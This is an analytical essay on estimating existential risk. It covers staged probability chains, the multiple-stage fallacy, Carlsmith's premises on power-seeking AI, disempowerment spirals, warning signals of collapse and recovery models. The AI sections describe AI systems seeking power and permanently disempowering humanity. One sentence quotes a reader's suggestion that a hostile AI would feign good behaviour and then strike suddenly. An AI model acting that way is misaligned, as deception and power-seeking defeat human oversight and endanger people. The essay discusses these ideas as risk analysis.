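The first stage stops the threat in most of the sturdy worlds, so four fifths of the worlds where the threat continues are fragile. The pass probability of the second stage is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Multiplying the numbers in the last column, as the chain rule requires, gives 20.6 per cent again. The error in the 6.25 per cent figure came from using 0.5 for all four stages.

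In this example, the pass probability rose only because getting through the first stage was evidence that the world was fragile. No world became weaker along the way. Failed corrections can also change the probability, either by doing damage that makes later stages harder to stop or by frightening people into preparing better.

If an uncertain factor raises or lowers the chance of passing every stage together, the chance of reaching the last stage is always higher than the product of the average chances for each stage. The gap grows with the number of stages. With ten stages instead of four, multiplying the averages gives 0.1 per cent, while the correct calculation gives 5.4 per cent.

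The American presidential election of 2016 shows how a common cause can mislead professionals. Donald Trump was behind in the polls in several states he needed. If each state's polls had been wrong for unrelated reasons, he would have been very unlikely to beat the polls in all of those states. But a shared polling error had understated his support in key states by two to six percentage points, according to Quanta Magazine (2016). The statistician Nate Silver's forecast had left the most room for uncertainty. A reader commenting on the Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20* similarly said that the consortium's model had accounted for shared errors less well than Silver's.

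The same problem arises when people rely on several safeguards at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) check seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm against seven conditions in which they might fail, to see how far the failures overlap. If every technique failed under exactly the same conditions, using several would give no more protection than using one.

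### The multiple-stage fallacy

Silver did worse at forecasting the Republican primary, which Trump won. In the summer of 2015 his website, FiveThirtyEight, described "six stages of doom" that Trump would have to survive to win the nomination. Silver initially put Trump's chances at 2 per cent (Fortune, 2016). A 50 per cent chance of surviving each stage gives almost the same figure, 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent.

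Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's list of the errors involved.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is a failure to condition on the earlier stages. He suspected that when Silver thought about Trump collecting delegates from March to June, Silver pictured the candidate as he seemed in 2015, rather than one who had won everything up to March. In Yudkowsky's view, Silver should have asked what the party and its voters must be like for Trump to have won those earlier stages. Yudkowsky thinks this is hard even for people who know they should do it, because imagining a surprise changes our minds much less than living through one.

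People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If a ten-stage process really has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the end, its pass probabilities must average about 99 per cent. Someone who won't go above 95 per cent at any stage will get an overall chance of at most 60 per cent, and someone who won't go above 80 per cent will get at most 11 per cent. This also means that anyone who wants an outcome to look unlikely can do so by adding more stages.

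A third error is to overlook other routes to the outcome. Some of the listed stages may not be necessary, and the outcome can come about in ways nobody listed. Yudkowsky did not think this error had much effect on the Trump forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

The Trump case is weaker evidence than it first appears. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes Silver's view that 2 or 5 per cent was too low an estimate of Trump's chances, but that 10 or 15 per cent, which a proper model might have given, would have been "entirely appropriate". Events with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory alone cannot show that Silver's estimate should have been much higher than that.

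His slowness to change his mind as the stages went by is more telling. In early January 2016 he still gave Trump a 12 or 13 per cent chance. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that observers could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and that January, and that his nomination was nearly inevitable by early February. By then, forecasters had seen Trump pass the early stages, so they no longer had to guess whether he would.

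### Replies, and the opposite mistake

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. For example, he had given a low probability to revival being too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He said he had also looked for alternative routes and found none likely enough to matter. He had wanted the answer to be high, and would have signed up if it had passed a threshold he set in advance.

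He conceded that it is very hard to take in an imagined surprise fully, so people should hold such estimates less firmly. He also acknowledged that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure, which he later corrected.

More broadly, Kaufman argued that breaking a question into steps makes people think about each one and helps them avoid overconfident plans. Businesses estimate how many people will become customers this way, by working out how many will get through each step. He says this works much better than guessing the total, and that two bad examples are too few to condemn a method. But a business can count how many people pass each step and correct its estimates, which no one can do for the later stages of human extinction. The method's success in business therefore supports using it mainly where records exist.

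The chain rule is valid, and a small product is not a sign of error, because some outcomes need many unlikely things to happen. Joe Carlsmith, whose staged estimate Yudkowsky's colleagues criticised, gives the example of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. A single estimate for the whole sequence would only hide how much has to happen.

People can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance of an outcome. Suppose someone lists ten routes to a disaster and gives each a 10 per cent chance. Adding them gives 100 per cent, which is wrong unless no two routes can occur together. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 65 per cent. If all ten depend on the same weakness, it may be as low as 10 per cent. Ignoring common causes therefore makes a list of alternative routes look too likely,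 but a chain of required steps look too unlikely.

Splitting an outcome into routes can also expose or create inconsistencies. Kaufman imagines a person who gives a 50 per cent chance to war of any kind, 50 per cent to war with Russia, and 50 per cent to war with China. These numbers are consistent only if the two wars always happen together.

### Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI

The best-known staged estimate of AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that are better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power would help carry them out. Carlsmith worries that they might pursue power in ways their makers did not intend, because power is useful for almost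 any goal.

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that is very pessimistic about AI, responded the same year in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). In 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, also estimated the probability of each premise. Each figure below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

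| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
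| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Only the fourth and fifth premises describe a disaster getting worse. The first three set out the conditions for it, and the sixth is mostly a judgement about what would make the future valuable.

Carlsmith gave the fifth premise 40 per cent because he thought people might still correct the problem after a trillion dollars of damage. Companies could withdraw products and governments could agree on bans. He compared this to nuclear accidents, which had led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. His main doubt was whether such measures would come in time if AI was improving very fast or cautious developers lost ground to reckless ones.

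He acknowledged that his method was open to most of the errors Yudkowsky describes. He called his result a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

As a check, he shortened the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent. But he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the versions, so their agreement is weak evidence on whether the number of premises influenced him.

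Soares thought the number of steps had influenced Carlsmith's estimate. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain drift towards 50 per cent at each step, so the total for n steps drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between them. This is suggestive, but sound judgements can also produce a total of 5 per cent, and Carlsmith had given specific reasons for each number.

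Soares also tested the effect on himself. He got 77 per cent with the three-premise version and 69 per cent with the six-premise version. The extra steps lowered his answer by eight percentage points, even though he was on guard against the effect. That distortion is far too small to explain the gap between 5 and 77 per cent.

Most of that gap comes from disagreements about AI and society. On the six-premise version, Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and the third and fifth premises alone account for a factor of more than five. On the fifth, they disagreed mainly about whether there would be a disaster big enough to alarm everyone but small enough to survive. Soares thought an AI capable of causing that much alarm would probably be capable of killing everyone. He also expected governments to waste any warning they got, as he thought they were doing with COVID-19 by failing to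 ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the COVID-19 example fairly compelling, but he still expected an AI attack that killed 50 million people to lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

Soares also objected to how the question was framed. Carlsmith's argument lists several things that must all go wrong, so middling numbers make survival look likely. One could instead list things that must all go right. Soares imagined someone giving 50 per cent to having at least 20 years to prepare, 75 per cent to the technical problem being fairly easy, and 60 per cent to researchers being careful and competent. Multiplied together, these give humanity only a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, since even a mediocre group of researchers could solve an easy problem. The objection that a list neglects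 other routes to its outcome therefore applies to both kinds of list.

Carlsmith argued that if one factor drives several premises, a good argument should make that factor a premise itself. For example, if Trump's skill as a campaigner carried him through every stage, forecasters should have asked how likely he was to be a good campaigner, then estimated his chances with and without that skill.

For AI, Carlsmith suggested that very fast progress or general incompetence in society might play this role. He saw little reason for the difficulty of the technical problem to depend on when advanced AI arrived. But the premises could still be linked even if the events had separate causes, because if the pessimists' early predictions came true, we would have a reason to trust their later ones.

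Carlsmith later told Soares that he was considering a stronger link between the fourth and fifth premises, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might also be worlds where people lose control completely. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for each premise. The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1 per cent, five times the product of their medians for the premises. Some of that difference may come from combining different people's answers, since the product of the medians for each premise need not equal the median of people's overall estimates.

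The first premise also matters less as AI improves. Someone who now regards it as settled would get about 8 per cent from Carlsmith's other five numbers. They should also reconsider those numbers, because if the systems arrive decades before 2070, there will be less time to make them safe and more time for things to go wrong by that date.

### Making a staged estimate

The following procedure guards against the errors on both sides of the dispute. It uses the engineered virus again, with the same invented numbers.

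1. Define the outcome and the date, here extinction by 2100, and write down a direct guess before breaking the question up.
2. Divide the process into stages. If passing one makes passing the next almost certain, merge the two.
3. Look for anything that affects several stages, and calculate the total separately for each case. Suppose one virus in five spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill. For these, g is 0.6 and e is 0.04, while for the others g is 0.1 and e is 0.0025. The averages across all the viruses are still 0.2 and 0.01. But p is now 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.0025) = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 5,000.
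4. Before estimating each pass probability, write down the likeliest reason why the earlier corrections failed. If health authorities missed the virus because it caused no symptoms for weeks, remote communities would probably miss it too. Use 95 or 99 per cent where the reason justifies it.
5. Add the other routes to the same outcome, such as an accidental release from a laboratory, and count any overlap between them only once.
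6. Make a separate estimate of the chance of survival from the things that would have to go right, allowing for ways to survive without some of them. If the chances of extinction and survival do not add up to 100 per cent, or the result is far from the direct guess, find the stage responsible and think about it again.
7. Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest values that seem reasonable for each stage, and publish the range along with the central figure.

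## Does a missed correction make the next one harder?

A missed correction can make a collapse more likely to continue past the next stage by destroying what people need to respond, or less likely by frightening them into preparing.

### Disempowerment spirals

Organised criminals who take over a city intimidate witnesses, bribe police officers and build a reputation that keeps everyone else quiet. Each success leaves the city less able to prevent the next. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) defines a *disempowerment spiral* as a feedback loop in which a threat reduces people's capacity to respond to that same threat. HIV is a biological example, since it destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

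They divide response capacity into three parts. *Reasoning capacity* is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do about it. Infiltrators in an intelligence service can damage this capacity by tampering with the information analysts rely on. People also overlook the danger during Turner's incubation period, but the danger itself doesn't necessarily cause them to overlook it.

*Implementation capacity* is the ability to carry out a response. A country whose enemy has bombed its semiconductor factories may know which weapons it needs but be unable to build them. *Coordination capacity* is the ability of a group to act together. Fear and unrest during a pandemic can make people too distrustful to cooperate, even if many of them know what would help. A single event can damage all three capacities. For example, if telephones and the internet fail, people cannot find out what is happening,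 organise themselves or send instructions.

Early in a spiral, people may still be able to contain the threat. They reach the point of no return, which Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt call the critical threshold, when containing the threat takes more power than they have left. Suppose a city has 100 honest police officers and needs 40 of them to break up a gang. Every month the gang corrupts or drives out a tenth of the honest officers, and it grows enough to raise the number needed by a fifth. After three months the city has 73 honest officers and needs 69. After four it has 66 and needs 83. The city can no longer break up the gang, although two thirds of its honest officers are still at work. At the same rate, it will take another year and a half for their number to fall below ten.

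The national government could still rescue the city by sending in its own police. Humanity as a whole has nobody outside to call on.

A process can also have several thresholds. In a pandemic, health authorities may lose the chance to limit the spread well before the damage to industry becomes permanent, and either could happen without humanity dying out.

Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt think most existential risks would involve a spiral. People have a fair amount of control over their environment today and would not choose a catastrophe, so they would have to lose some of that control first. It is also easier to imagine them losing it gradually, as in gradual disempowerment by AI, than all at once. The two writers concede that this argument is not tight. The best counterargument they can think of is that humanity may never have had enough power to foresee or control the largest dangers.

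One reader of *Disempowerment spirals* on the website LessWrong objected that the public would probably react if the power of AI became obvious, so a hostile AI would do better to feign good behaviour and then strike suddenly. The essay's examples can't show how often people react in time, because most are cases where the response failed. HIV weakens the immune system, but after many other infections the body is better at fighting the same germ.

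### Shocks that weaken other defences

A spiral usually weakens people's defences against other threats too. Patients with untreated HIV die of infections that a healthy body would survive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term *risk factor* for anything that weakens defences against many dangers at once, whether or not it could cause extinction itself. A regional war, for example, might hinder cooperation between governments and so make a later pandemic harder to contain.

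Two shocks that people could survive separately may be disastrous in quick succession. In 1977, a terrorist attack on another airport forced planes to divert to Tenerife. The resulting congestion removed a safeguard, the use of separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two planes collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes close together might cause extinction in the same way, even if neither would have done so alone.

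Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* why links between countries can help with small shocks but make large ones worse. They borrow the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, trade lets a country import food after a bad harvest, but a large enough disruption can spread through the same trade links.

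An attempted correction can add to the damage. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own people, which usually pushes world prices up further. A successful correction can create what Arnscheidt and colleagues call *latent risk*, a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. For example, governments might one day cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or a pandemic then stopped the spraying, the planet would warm rapidly while people were already struggling with the first disaster.

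### When damage leads to reform

A disaster can also make later corrections easier, because it draws public attention to a neglected danger, shifts political influence and gives governments a reason to act. Two earlier slides at Aberfan had not even led the Coal Board to adopt a policy on tipping, but the disaster there led to a new framework for workplace safety.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested whether disasters generally lead to reform. They used reports in which 85 countries scored their own progress on 22 recommended measures for reducing disaster risk, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). They compared each country's average score for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015, then checked whether scores rose more in countries where floods, storms and other natural hazards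 had been unusually frequent or severe during the first period. They judged severity by deaths, people affected and economic losses, and compared each country with its own long-term average.

About three quarters of the countries reported progress and a fifth reported a decline, but their experience of disasters did not explain the difference. The correlation between disaster experience and progress was very weak and slightly negative, and it stayed weak when the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and the type of disaster.

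Countries differed a great deal. Chile and Japan are both rich and had suffered disasters of similar severity by their own standards, but Chile's average score rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly changed.

Nohrstedt and colleagues cite several reasons from earlier research why disasters may not lead to reform. Countries that often suffer disasters may spend money on recovery instead of prevention. Politicians may argue over blame, which makes it harder to learn what went wrong. Leaders who want to restore order may fall back on existing policies.

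The study is a limited test of learning. Governments scored their own work, and the researchers validated the scores of only two countries. The records cover disasters that did harm, so they cannot show whether near misses lead to reform. Some reforms may also have come too late to count. The new safety framework after Aberfan, for example, took eight years. Still, the result gives good reason not to assume that a disaster will make the next correction easier.

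### Four stages with a changing chance of correction

These two mechanisms can have a large effect. Suppose a process has four stages and a 50 per cent chance of correction at the first. In one case, each failure damages response capacity and multiplies the chance of correction at the next stage by 0.6. In another, each failure teaches people something and multiplies that chance by 1.2.

| | Failures weaken the response | Failures change nothing | Failures strengthen the response |
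|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of correction at stage 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance at stage 2 | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance at stage 3 | 18% | 50% | 72% |
| Chance at stage 4 | 10.8% | 50% | 86.4% |
| Processes that reach the end | 25.6% | 6.25% | 0.76% |

The probability of passing each stage is 1 minus the chance of correction, so the chance of reaching the end is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.82 × 0.892 = 0.256 in the first column and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.28 × 0.136 = 0.0076 in the last. The process is about 34 times as likely to reach the end in the first case, although people had the same chance of stopping it at the start in both.

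Extra stages add little safety once a spiral is under way. If the chance of correction stays at 50 per cent, going from four stages to eight cuts the share of processes that reach the end from 6.25 to 0.4 per cent. In the weakening case, the share falls only from 25.6 to about 22 per cent, because there is almost no chance of correction in the added stages. The strengthening rule cannot extend to a fifth stage, because the chance of correction would exceed 100 per cent.

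Missed corrections may also make the next one easier at first and harder later. Limited damage can alarm people while leaving their institutions intact, and heavier damage can then destroy those institutions. If the first failure multiplies the chance of correction by 1.2 and each of the next two multiplies it by 0.6, about 10 per cent of processes reach the end. That is more than if failures had no effect on later corrections, even though people learned from the first one.

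These multipliers are invented. If the scores that Nohrstedt and colleagues studied reflect the chance of correction, the average multiplier for ordinary natural disasters is close to 1. But those countries still had governments able to file reports, so the study does not cover disasters that destroy the government.

Historical records are also hard to interpret because the failure rate can rise from one stage to the next for different reasons. Suppose that half of all troubled states fail to correct a crisis in its first stage, and 70 per cent of those fail again in the second. The first stage may have weakened these states, or they may have been weaker than the others from the start. To tell which, a historian would need to measure the same states' capacity to respond before and after the first stage.

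### Can anyone detect the threshold in time?

Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people will usually be able to pinpoint the critical threshold. Ecologists have proposed slower recovery from small shocks as a general warning sign that a system is near a tipping point. They call this *critical slowing down*, and often picture it as a ball in a bowl. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly after each push, and a smaller push is enough to knock it out.

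Suppose a bad harvest leaves a society 100 houses short of its normal building rate. If it makes up half the shortfall each year, it is 50 houses short after one year and 25 after two. If it makes up only a tenth each year, it is 90 short after one year and 81 after two, and other shocks arrive before it has recovered from the first.

This leaves two traces in the records. Each year looks more like the one before, which statisticians measure as *autocorrelation*, and the swings around the normal level get larger, which they measure as *variance*. In the simplest model, the deviation from normal in year t is

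x(t) = a × x(t−1) + a random shock

where a is the share of last year's deviation that remains. The autocorrelation from one year to the next is then a, and the variance of x is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − a². If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples even though the shocks are no bigger than before.

*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) looked for these traces among farmers in the American Southwest between about 500 and 1300. The researchers used tree rings in building timber to count the trees cut each year. Construction boomed and collapsed several times, and after the collapses people often changed where they lived, how they built and what pottery they made. The researchers measured autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, 60 years long for most periods, and both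 rose before four of the five transformations. They calculated a probability of 0.0038 that such rises in autocorrelation would occur by chance. Bad harvests alone did not explain the collapses, because people had come through equally bad ones before.

The most dramatic transformation was the exception. In the late 1200s, all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet, and the record shows no clear rise in either measure beforehand. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that drought and outside pressure drove this departure, though they acknowledge that the record may be too short and noisy to show a trend.

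*Anticipating societal collapse; Hints from the Stone Age* (Scheffer, 2016) describes research that found similar warning signs before Stone Age societies collapsed. In the Pueblo study, however, the researchers first identified each collapse and then examined the years before it. Every period they chose ended in a collapse, so they could count misses but not false alarms.

A comparison of two Pueblo regions helps interpret the false alarms. In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) used surveys of more than 2,500 dwellings to measure how much settlements differed in size. The variation rose sharply in both Zuni and Mesa Verde before the upheavals of the 1200s. At Mesa Verde there was violence, and the whole population, probably well over 25,000 people, left. At Zuni, people moved into large planned towns within a generation and stayed in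 the region.

The two regions differed in their institutions. Between 1225 and 1275, nearly half the communal buildings at Zuni were of kinds used only by small groups. Over the next 50 years there were no such buildings, and people gathered in open plazas instead. Mesa Verde kept its restricted buildings to the end, and its plazas came to vary much more in size, which Spielmann and colleagues interpret as a sign of rival factions. They conclude that Zuni's institutions managed the change by including more people. A comparison of only two regions is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that a strained society's capacity to respond affects whether it collapses or adapts.

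The two studies also disagree about Mesa Verde, which lies in the area the farmers abandoned. Spielmann and colleagues found a warning in the size of settlements and plazas, while Scheffer and colleagues found none in tree felling. An observer at the time would have needed to know which of these measures to watch.

Lakes allow a stricter test, because scientists have long records both of lakes that changed abruptly and of lakes that did not. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested several methods on plankton records from nine lakes. Of these records, 44 led up to a critical transition and 242 did not. The classic moving-window method, which Scheffer and colleagues had used for the Pueblo data, classified only about 29 per cent of yearly records correctly, which is worse than chance. The best method reached 71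 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

A high detection rate can be misleading. One version of a machine-learning model detected 88 per cent of the approaching transitions in the yearly records, but correctly identified only 6 per cent of the records without one. Another version correctly identified 97 per cent of the records without a transition, but detected only 8 per cent of the transitions.

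Theory gives good reasons to expect both kinds of error. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain that a system may not slow down first if a sudden shock or an unlucky run of small ones tips it over, or if conditions change too fast for it to adjust. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm would probably give no such warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that even a correct signal does not show when the change will come. Slowing down can also occur without any abrupt shift, as Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) note in *Early warning signals*. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never have a critical transition.

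Models of bee colonies predict slowing down before a collapse, so beehives are a further test. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, found the expected trends in hive temperatures, but these did little to distinguish the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better guide, but still a modest one. In simulations, the researchers needed longer and more detailed records than beekeepers usually have.

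Anyone who uses such a signal must also decide how strong it has to be before they act. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a low threshold gave up to 16 days' warning but set off false alarms in more than 50 per cent of safe cases. A higher threshold cut this false-positive rate to about 10 per cent and still detected up to 65 per cent of the collapses.

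Even the stricter threshold would produce mostly false alarms if collapse is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 monitored societies are approaching a collapse. The signal would catch about 33 of them but also raise the alarm in 95 of the 950 that are safe, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be real. That may justify sending inspectors or topping up food stocks, but few governments would evacuate a city or impose emergency rule on such odds.

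## What if recovery is possible even after collapse?

If the warnings fail and a civilisation collapses, the survivors may rebuild it. Rebuilding is one more correction, part of the resilience layer, but a rebuilt civilisation can collapse again. Sienicki and Sienicki define civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain today's global civilisation, such as its technology, economy and institutions. They treat how long a collapse lasts and whether people can recover as separate questions, since people might still recover after centuries.

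### A formula for repeated collapse

Multiplying pass probabilities works for a process that goes through each stage once. Suppose our civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing before it becomes lastingly secure, and the survivors of a collapse have a 10 per cent chance of dying out without rebuilding. The product, 5 per cent, is only the chance that humanity dies out after the *first* collapse. In another 45 per cent of cases, people rebuild and face the same dangers again, and the product leaves out what happens next.

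A *Markov chain* can include these returns. It is a set of states, with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. The simplest useful version has four states: a working civilisation, a collapsed one, extinction and lasting security. A process that enters extinction or lasting security stays there.

Let s be the chance that a working civilisation reaches lasting security before its next collapse, and r the chance that people recover from a collapse. P is the chance that they reach security eventually, however many attempts it takes. They may succeed at the first attempt, with probability s. Otherwise they collapse, with probability 1 − s, and recover with probability r. They are then back where they started, so their chance of success from there is P again:

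P = s + (1 − s)rP

Moving both P terms to the left gives P × (1 − (1 − s)r) = s, and therefore

P = s / (1 − (1 − s)r)

With s = 0.5 and r = 0.9, P is 0.5/0.55, or about 91 per cent. The chance of extinction is then about 9 per cent, nearly twice the 5 per cent given by the simple product. If r is only 0.5, P falls to 0.5/0.75, or about 67 per cent.

Under the same formula, a collapse lowers the chance of eventual security from P to rP, a loss of (1 − r)P, while extinction lowers it to zero. With r = 0.9, a collapse does a tenth as much damage to humanity's prospects as extinction.

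These results depend on s and r staying the same in every round. This would require the survivors of a fifth collapse to find as much fuel and metal as the survivors of the first, and to have learned nothing from the earlier failures. The formula also leaves out any limit on humanity's time and the possibility of permanent stagnation.

Suppose instead that r stays at 0.9 but s starts at 0.5 and halves after each collapse, because every civilisation uses up resources that the next one needs. P then falls from 91 per cent to about 68. The first collapse would cut P to 35 per cent, so that collapse would do nearly half as much damage as extinction.

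### A chain that separates our time from later ones

The online writer Arepo (2023), in *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, describes a chain with seven states. The two final states are extinction and an *interstellar* civilisation, which has self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems and which Arepo treats as lastingly secure. In between, a civilisation can be *preindustrial*, or *industrial* but still unable to wreck itself. Once it has weapons such as nuclear bombs, it enters what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". If it gets through, it may become *multiplanetary*, with at least two settlements that could each survive without the other.

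Arepo treats our time of perils, which began in 1945, as a different state from any later one. A later civilisation would have to survive its own equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to get back to our level of technology, and would have little or no fossil fuel. But it could also learn from the earlier catastrophe and the earlier civilisation's technology.

Arepo's *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* offers calculators based on such chains. The fuller one takes about 65 inputs and counts past collapses, so users can make each rebuilding harder than the last. Arepo ran it with pessimistic and optimistic inputs. David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters, supplied a third set.

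| Chance of eventual lasting security | Arepo, pessimistic | Denkenberger | Arepo, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From today | 38% | 62% | 70% |
| From a preindustrial state after one collapse | 22% | 45% | 59% |
| From an industrial state after one collapse | 25% | 57% | 69% |
| Damage from falling to a preindustrial state, compared with extinction | 44% | 27% | 17% |

Arepo admits that the inputs are guesses and leans towards the pessimistic ones. The pattern across the columns is more useful than any single figure. The lower the chance that people could rebuild and then survive another time of perils, the closer a collapse comes to being as bad as extinction. Anyone who works only on preventing extinction because they expect survivors of anything less to recover is therefore relying on the table's more optimistic estimates.

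Arepo generally assumes that prospects decline from round to round, because each civilisation takes the resources that are easiest to reach. In some runs, prospects improve slightly in the second or third time of perils, if renewable energy is about as easy to build on as coal and people can copy the machines they find in the ruins. But people must first survive a collapse to reach those later periods, and that lowers their chances.

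The calculators do not model advanced AI separately, a gap Arepo particularly wants to fill. AI might quickly bring extinction or lasting security, and either would prevent later rounds.

### Simulated cycles of collapse

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures, running each one 200 times over 1,000 years. In the model, a civilisation uses up a stock of resources while its technology grows by a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades, and starts again with a fraction of its original resources.

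One scenario, "Ouroboros", can be worked out by hand. The civilisation starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. After 70 dormant years it restarts with 35 per cent of the original stock, or 280 units, which last another 215 years. The second collapse comes around the year 900, and the civilisation is active for about 86 per cent of the millennium. The simulations varied these numbers slightly and gave an average of 87 per cent.

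In seven of the ten futures, the civilisation collapsed in every run. In two it never did, but Blanco and her co-authors had given those two no resource depletion or random disasters. They based their inputs on assumptions about how different kinds of government behave, which they say do not come from observation. "Living with the Land", which they describe as a low-impact society, has the fastest depletion rate and is active only 38 per cent of the time. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* quotes their conclusion that a civilisation's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design". That is largely true in the simulation because they set the inputs for each future themselves.

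The simulations are more useful for showing which changes matter. In most of the futures that collapsed, the depletion rate and the share of resources available after a collapse made the biggest difference. Small changes near a threshold could turn a mostly dormant civilisation into a mostly active one. The amount of technology that survived made almost no difference, but only because the equations give technology no effect on resources or disasters.

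Blanco and colleagues cannot estimate r, because they programmed every collapsed civilisation to recover. They also set the average dormant period at 100 years or less, far shorter than most estimates based on history.

### How long might rebuilding take?

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates how long survivors who have gone back to hunting and gathering would take to rebuild an industrial society, by adding up three past transitions. In the Near East, farming took about 2,000 years to go from early attempts to an established practice. Records from 23 regions suggest that early farming societies need about 2,500 more years to become complex pre-industrial states. The last step, to industry, took about 500 years, judging by how workers moved out of farming. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

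These figures assume a stable, warm climate. They also cover only transitions that succeeded, so they cannot show how often people would fail. Humans lived without farming for most of their 200,000 years. Industrialisation arguably began only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Jehn thinks people would probably get back to a pre-industrial level, but is quite uncertain about anything beyond that.

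Luisa Rodriguez was more optimistic in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020. She expected farming to return within years if the climate allowed it, partly because people had invented it independently in several places. For industry, she started from an average wait of 10,000 years after the beginning of farming. She then estimated how much faster or slower progress would be the second time:

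| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover goods and machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving books and knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology after the catastrophe | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain's industrial revolution came unusually early by luck, and the average wait is really 90,000 years, the range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

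She calls the largest factor, institutions and values, very speculative. Without it, the first range would be roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

Rodriguez put the chance of recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent, assuming that only natural extinction, with a yearly probability of 1 in 870,000, could prevent it. Her estimate therefore excludes the possibility that people survive but never industrialise again. She now thinks such stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for a very long time.

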